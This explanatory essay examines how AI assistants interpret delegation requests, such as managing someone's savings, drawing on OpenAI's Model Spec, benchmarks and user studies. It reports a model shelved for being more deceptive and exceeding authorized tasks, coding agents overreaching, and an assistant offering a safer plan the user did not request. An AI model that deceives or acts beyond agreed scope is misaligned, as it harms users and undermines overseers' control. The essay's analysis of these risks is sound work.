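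By default, OpenAI gives no authority to quoted text, web pages or the output of software tools, and a model should treat any instructions in them as information rather than commands. Suppose the savings assistant opens an email from a bank that reads "Move your balance to our new account today." The email is evidence of what the bank wants, but it doesn't authorize a transfer unless the principal has told the assistant to follow the bank's instructions.

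The rank of a rule also determines what a user has to do to change it.

| Rank | Example of a rule | What lets a user change it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Don't reveal people's private information | Nothing |
| User | Be truthful and objective | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Avoid swearing | An explicit instruction or a clue, such as a request to talk like a realistic pirate |

Good evidence about what the user wants is enough to override a guideline-rank default, but overriding a user-rank default takes an explicit instruction from the user, however confident the model is. This requirement resembles *A(u)*, the separate set of permitted actions that limits what an assistant may do based on its beliefs.

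The 2026 version moved the rule about controlling side effects from root to user rank, according to Mowshowitz, who regrets the change. A principal could now presumably say "Never mind the penalty for early withdrawal" and have the assistant go ahead with the withdrawal. "You decide" is a much weaker basis for ignoring the penalty, because the person may not know there is one.

### Agreeing the scope of a hand-over

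OpenAI's 2025 rules on autonomy cover the situation closest to the savings request. Before a model starts a long task, the model and the user should share an understanding of what it may do, which costs and side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant first restates the plan, including a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether it is right.

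Every such agreement needs a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new agreement. "From now on" sets no time limit, so a savings assistant under these rules would have to add one. It could propose three months and then ask the user to renew.

OpenAI requires the assistant to stay within the agreed limits, even when it thinks going beyond them would help the user. An assistant that has permission to manage one deposit should therefore leave the other savings alone, even when it is 98% sure the person would like it to manage them all. It can say it thinks a wider arrangement would work better and ask for one.

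If the user's goals are unclear, the assistant should minimise the irreversible harm that a misunderstanding could cause. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete promotional emails from the past six months. The recommended reply offers to show a list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Some users would find this fussy, since they had already specified which emails to delete. But the assistant only proposes the safer plan, so the user can repeat the original request.

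### Deciding what someone "really" wants

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes a broader aim for the 2026 version. As models take more consequential actions, OpenAI wants them to go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the spec's core values include faithfulness to human intent, as well as human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want.

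That aim could easily justify too much reinterpretation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model following instructions only literally is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own.

OpenAI tells the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and to raise this with them. For example, the model can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it. It shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. If the savings assistant predicts that the person will regret a five-year bond, it has a reason to mention the risk or suggest waiting a day, but not to buy something else.

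Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, because a brief warning takes little time and the user can still send the email. A harder case is a tired person who has heard the warning, repeats that the assistant should decide, and seems likely to regret it. OpenAI's principle favours accepting that answer, and the rules on scope and side effects limit the damage if the person does regret it.

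Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their assistants to use context to work out what an instruction means, and to leave the final choice about a user's own affairs largely to the user. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement to distinguish between interpreting an instruction and making the user's choice for them, while OpenAI specifies more of that boundary in advance. A principal can check more easily whether an assistant has broken a time limit than whether it has shown poor judgement. Time and spending limits are also easier to enforce in software outside the model.

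Models don't always behave as their developers intend. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about intended behaviour and reported compliance gaps of up to 20%. It generated prompts aimed at particular statements and used language models to judge the answers. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully match its Model Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead.

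### A test that rewards handing the decision back

HumanAgencyBench, by Sturgeon and colleagues, uses 3,000 simulated user messages to measure six kinds of behaviour. Two of the six are directly relevant to requests to take over. In "Defer Important Decisions", a user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. In "Ask Clarifying Questions", the user's question leaves out something essential.

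A language model scores each answer, starting from 10 points and subtracting for faults. An answer loses 4 points, for example, if its clarifying questions miss the most important unknown. An assistant that asked about someone's preferred bank but not when they would need the money might lose those points. The score can't fall below zero.

Sturgeon and colleagues use written answers because models in early trials sometimes chose multiple-choice options that contradicted their free-form answers. They tested 25 models and found low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers and behaviours. More capable models didn't consistently do better. Two of the models they used to illustrate the scoring, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from March and October 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

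Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but the least in a test called "Avoid Value Manipulation". Its simulated users hold an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit like money. One such user might want a savings account whose number reads the same backwards, even though the account pays less interest. A model loses points if it steers the user towards an account that pays more. In terms of reward inference, a model that does this has too strong a prior that everybody wants what most people want, and gives too little weight to what this user has said.

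In their test of important decisions, Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people shouldn't rely on current models for consequential decisions after a single brief message, partly because the assistant would then be the source of the choice. That is a sensible default when the model knows almost nothing about the user, but it is disputable. Returning the decision isn't always the most respectful response, such as when a grieving person needs somebody to put a deposit somewhere safe for a few weeks.

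The test's design makes this problem worse. Models consistently handed decisions back in early trials, so Sturgeon and colleagues added arguments for why the model should decide, such as the user's stress. The benchmark treats these arguments as pressure to resist, but on the evidential reading they are also information about the user. Stress makes a settled wish for a permanent transfer less likely, but a real wish for relief from this decision more likely.

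Another of the six tests, "Maintain Social Boundaries", is relevant to the savings request. In it, a user proposes a personal or professional relationship with the model, and the model loses points if it agrees. Sturgeon and colleagues mention financial adviser as one of the roles that current assistants can't fill as a human would. An assistant that agreed to manage somebody's savings "from now on" could therefore score badly even if the person had thought it through and set clear limits.

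Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what supports agency, that some policy experts favour nudging people towards particular choices, and that the right boundaries may change as models improve. They discourage treating the benchmark as a score to maximise. They compared the scores given by four leading models and, for a subset of answers, by 468 people. This comparison can show whether the automatic scorer applies the criteria as people would, but not whether the criteria are right.

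A fairer test of how an assistant responds when someone hands it a decision would continue for several turns, because a single reply doesn't show whether the assistant is checking what the person wants or will never agree to decide. The test could reward an assistant for making a reversible choice, asking how much it should decide, and then accepting the person's answer.

### When users like giving up too much

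Users may be pleased with an answer that serves them badly, so simulated conversations can miss a problem that real ones show. In 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, values in 1 in 2,100 and actions in 1 in 6,000. Even the lowest rate amounts to around 250 conversations.

Users generally rated risky conversations above average, but they gave below-average ratings when the conversation contained signs that they had acted on the assistant's value judgements or on words it had written for them. Ratings stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

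Training an assistant mainly on immediate ratings could therefore teach it to accept too many hand-over requests. The person with the savings might rate the conversation highly the evening they stop worrying about the deposit, long before they know how the investment turned out. Asking again after three months would provide better evidence, though it still wouldn't reveal a mistake the person hadn't noticed.

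### What people say they would delegate

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each participant judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, including travel, health and personal finance. Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than tasks involving mental health, physical health or professional work.

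Participants wanted more automation when they trusted the AI agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money. They wanted less when they thought automation would make the task less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. These are associations in a survey of hypothetical cases, so they don't show that raising trust, for example, would make people delegate more.

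In their own words, many participants favoured letting the AI do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say. People often seem to want to hand over the work of deciding but keep the right to decide, so an assistant that treats every broad request as handing over both will often overreach. Wheeler and colleagues also cite an audit of 844 work tasks in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI.

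*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that liking an assistant's advice is different from letting it act. The researchers measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisors answered each dilemma. One recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, but for reasons the participant cared less about. Another reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. The third recommended the favoured option and reasoned from the participant's values.

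In 40% of cases, participants choosing whom to ask picked the advisor that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision, making it the most common choice. They may have wanted a challenge from somebody who cared about the same things. When they considered giving the advisors new tasks, their preferences shifted 12.9 percentage points from that advisor towards the one that shared both their reasons and their decision.

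Participants were also much less willing to use any advisor when it would act for them. They chose none in 38% of cases, compared with 12% when the task was only to consult. So even when an assistant's values closely match a person's, the person often doesn't want it to act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, and people might become more willing after seeing an assistant act well. Still, a principal's enjoyment of discussing investments with an assistant for a year is rather weak evidence that they want it to trade.

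### When delegating produced better results

People's preferences about control don't always lead to the best results. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. Players took turns offering trades of coloured chips, such as seven red for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player. A game lasted nine turns, and players kept the value they gained.

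Each participant played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI system. An Advisor suggested a move, a Coach commented on the player's own move, and a Delegate acted for the player. Participants could use the help or play by themselves on any turn. 44% of them preferred the Advisor and only 19% the Delegate, but only the Delegate significantly raised the group's total gains.

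The Delegate did better because people couldn't filter its proposals. With the Advisor and the Coach, players often changed or ignored AI suggestions that would have created more value. When players used the Delegate, unassisted players in their group also gained, by 21.6%. There was only suggestive evidence that delegating helped the players who did it.

This is good evidence that insisting on human control can make results worse, but the game leaves out the hardest part of the savings problem, which is working out what the person wants. The researchers gave each player a fixed value for every colour. Milli and colleagues' theorem predicts that an assistant with the right reward function can do better on average than a person who makes mistakes. With real savings, a principal who rejects a good-looking fund may be making a mistake or may object to the companies in it.

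Even in the game, some of the filtering may have reflected wishes that the score didn't measure. Zhu and colleagues found that players adjusted the AI's offers to fit cautious social norms. If players valued appearing fair to the others, the Delegate could have raised their scores while ignoring something they cared about. Zhu and colleagues suggest a design in which the AI acts by default, but the person has a short time to veto each action. This would keep much of the benefit while allowing for such wishes.

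### Agents that go beyond their task

Such limits help only if the assistant follows them. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. By then, OpenAI had been telling its models for at least eleven months to keep strictly to an agreed scope, so the written rule hadn't been enough.

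These internal tests worked as intended, since they stopped the release, but they don't show how often agents exceed their permission in ordinary use. Coding agents often changed the wrong thing when tested with ambiguous instructions, which suggests that some overreach comes from misunderstanding. The remedy for that is better inference and more questions. An agent that understands the limits and ignores them needs a different remedy, such as an account that caps how much money it can move.

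The wider question of how much people should hand over to AI became a public dispute in November 2026, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's head of AI and the head of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car.
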